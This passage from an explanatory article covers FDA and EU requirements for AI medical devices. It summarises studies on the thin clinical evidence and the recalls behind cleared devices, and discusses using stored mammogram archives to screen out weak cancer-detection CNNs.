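The FDA has separate, final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), for manufacturers that plan to change a model after clearance.

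In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to back their claims with a clinical evaluation. For most diagnostic software, an independent certification body then reviews the evidence. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need such a review. Their test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the manufacturer measured it. These duties will not apply to medical devices before August 2027. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of test patients or explicitly require confidence intervals.

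Neither regulator requires a manufacturer to show that its CNN is the best available architecture. A device can meet the requirements even if a fairly tuned ResNet50 would have done as well, and ranking first in a paper does not guarantee that a CNN will meet them.

### The evidence behind cleared devices

Many AI-enabled medical devices on the market have little public evidence behind them. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined 903 devices and found clinical performance studies for 505 of them, or 56%, according to Hayes (2025). It used only public FDA documents, so it may have missed evidence that manufacturers gave the agency but the agency did not publish.

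Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025:

| Evidence | Devices |
|---|---|
| FDA-authorised AI devices | 1,357 |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 |
| Trial results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 |
| Trial of patient outcomes, such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 |

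Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only three of the registered trials. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. The trial count is probably too low, because Abulibdeh and colleagues found registrations through links in FDA documents, and a trial that university researchers organised after clearance could easily have no such link.

The proposed requirements increase in stages, which epocrates summarises as tests on representative stored data before clearance, prospective studies in the clinic around the time of clearance, and trials of patient outcomes afterwards. These requirements would fill a real gap, but not every device needs the last stage. The FDA's list covers software with very different functions, and a program that measures organ size can prove useful without a survival trial. The case for an outcome trial is much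 stronger when a program selects which mammograms only one radiologist will read.

Recalls give some evidence of how devices perform after clearance. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 devices, 60 of which were recalled a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors.

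It is less certain that better evidence before clearance prevents recalls. Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled. At any given time, the estimated risk of recall was 39% higher for devices with missing information on clinical studies than for devices with published studies. But the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to 252% higher, so there may be no link. Recalls are also an imperfect sign of harm, since a device may never be recalled if nobody notices the cancers it misses.

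### What a comparison on stored images is good for

Researchers can't run a randomised trial of every CNN, so they need a quick way to discard weak ones. At MASAI's cancer rates, a prospective study would need about 50,000 women to include 400 cancers. A hospital archive might supply 400 mammograms with cancer and 1,600 without, and one graphics processor could run several trained CNNs on all of them within hours. Researchers could test every CNN on the same patients without putting any patient at risk.

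Such a test is more useful for rejecting models than for approving them. A CNN that does badly on good-quality images from a familiar hospital is unlikely to do well in a busy clinic, but one that does well on those images may still fail on images from other hospitals, as many have. Suppose one CNN detects 80% of 400 cancers, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and another detects 60% with the same number of false alarms. Researchers can drop the weaker one unless they expect it to catch cancers that radiologists miss.

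The filter has to use a suitable measure. Filtering by accuracy would have discarded model A in the net-benefit example, although A was the best model for anyone who considers a missed cancer much worse than a false alarm. Every CNN also needs the same tuning budget, because researchers are unlikely to test a discarded model again.

If radiologists overlooked a cancer, the archive may label the image as healthy, and a CNN that spots the cancer will be marked wrong. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, avoided this by using the earlier screening mammograms of 429 women who were later diagnosed with interval cancer. Two radiologists reviewed each mammogram and checked whether the AI program had marked the right place. This could show that the program had marked a cancer, but not that a radiologist in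 a busy screening service would have acted on the mark.

If several CNNs pass the filter with similar results, a small difference in accuracy is a poor reason to choose between them. A hospital could instead ask which one has prospective evidence from similar patients, works with its scanners, and catches the cancers its own radiologists tend to miss.
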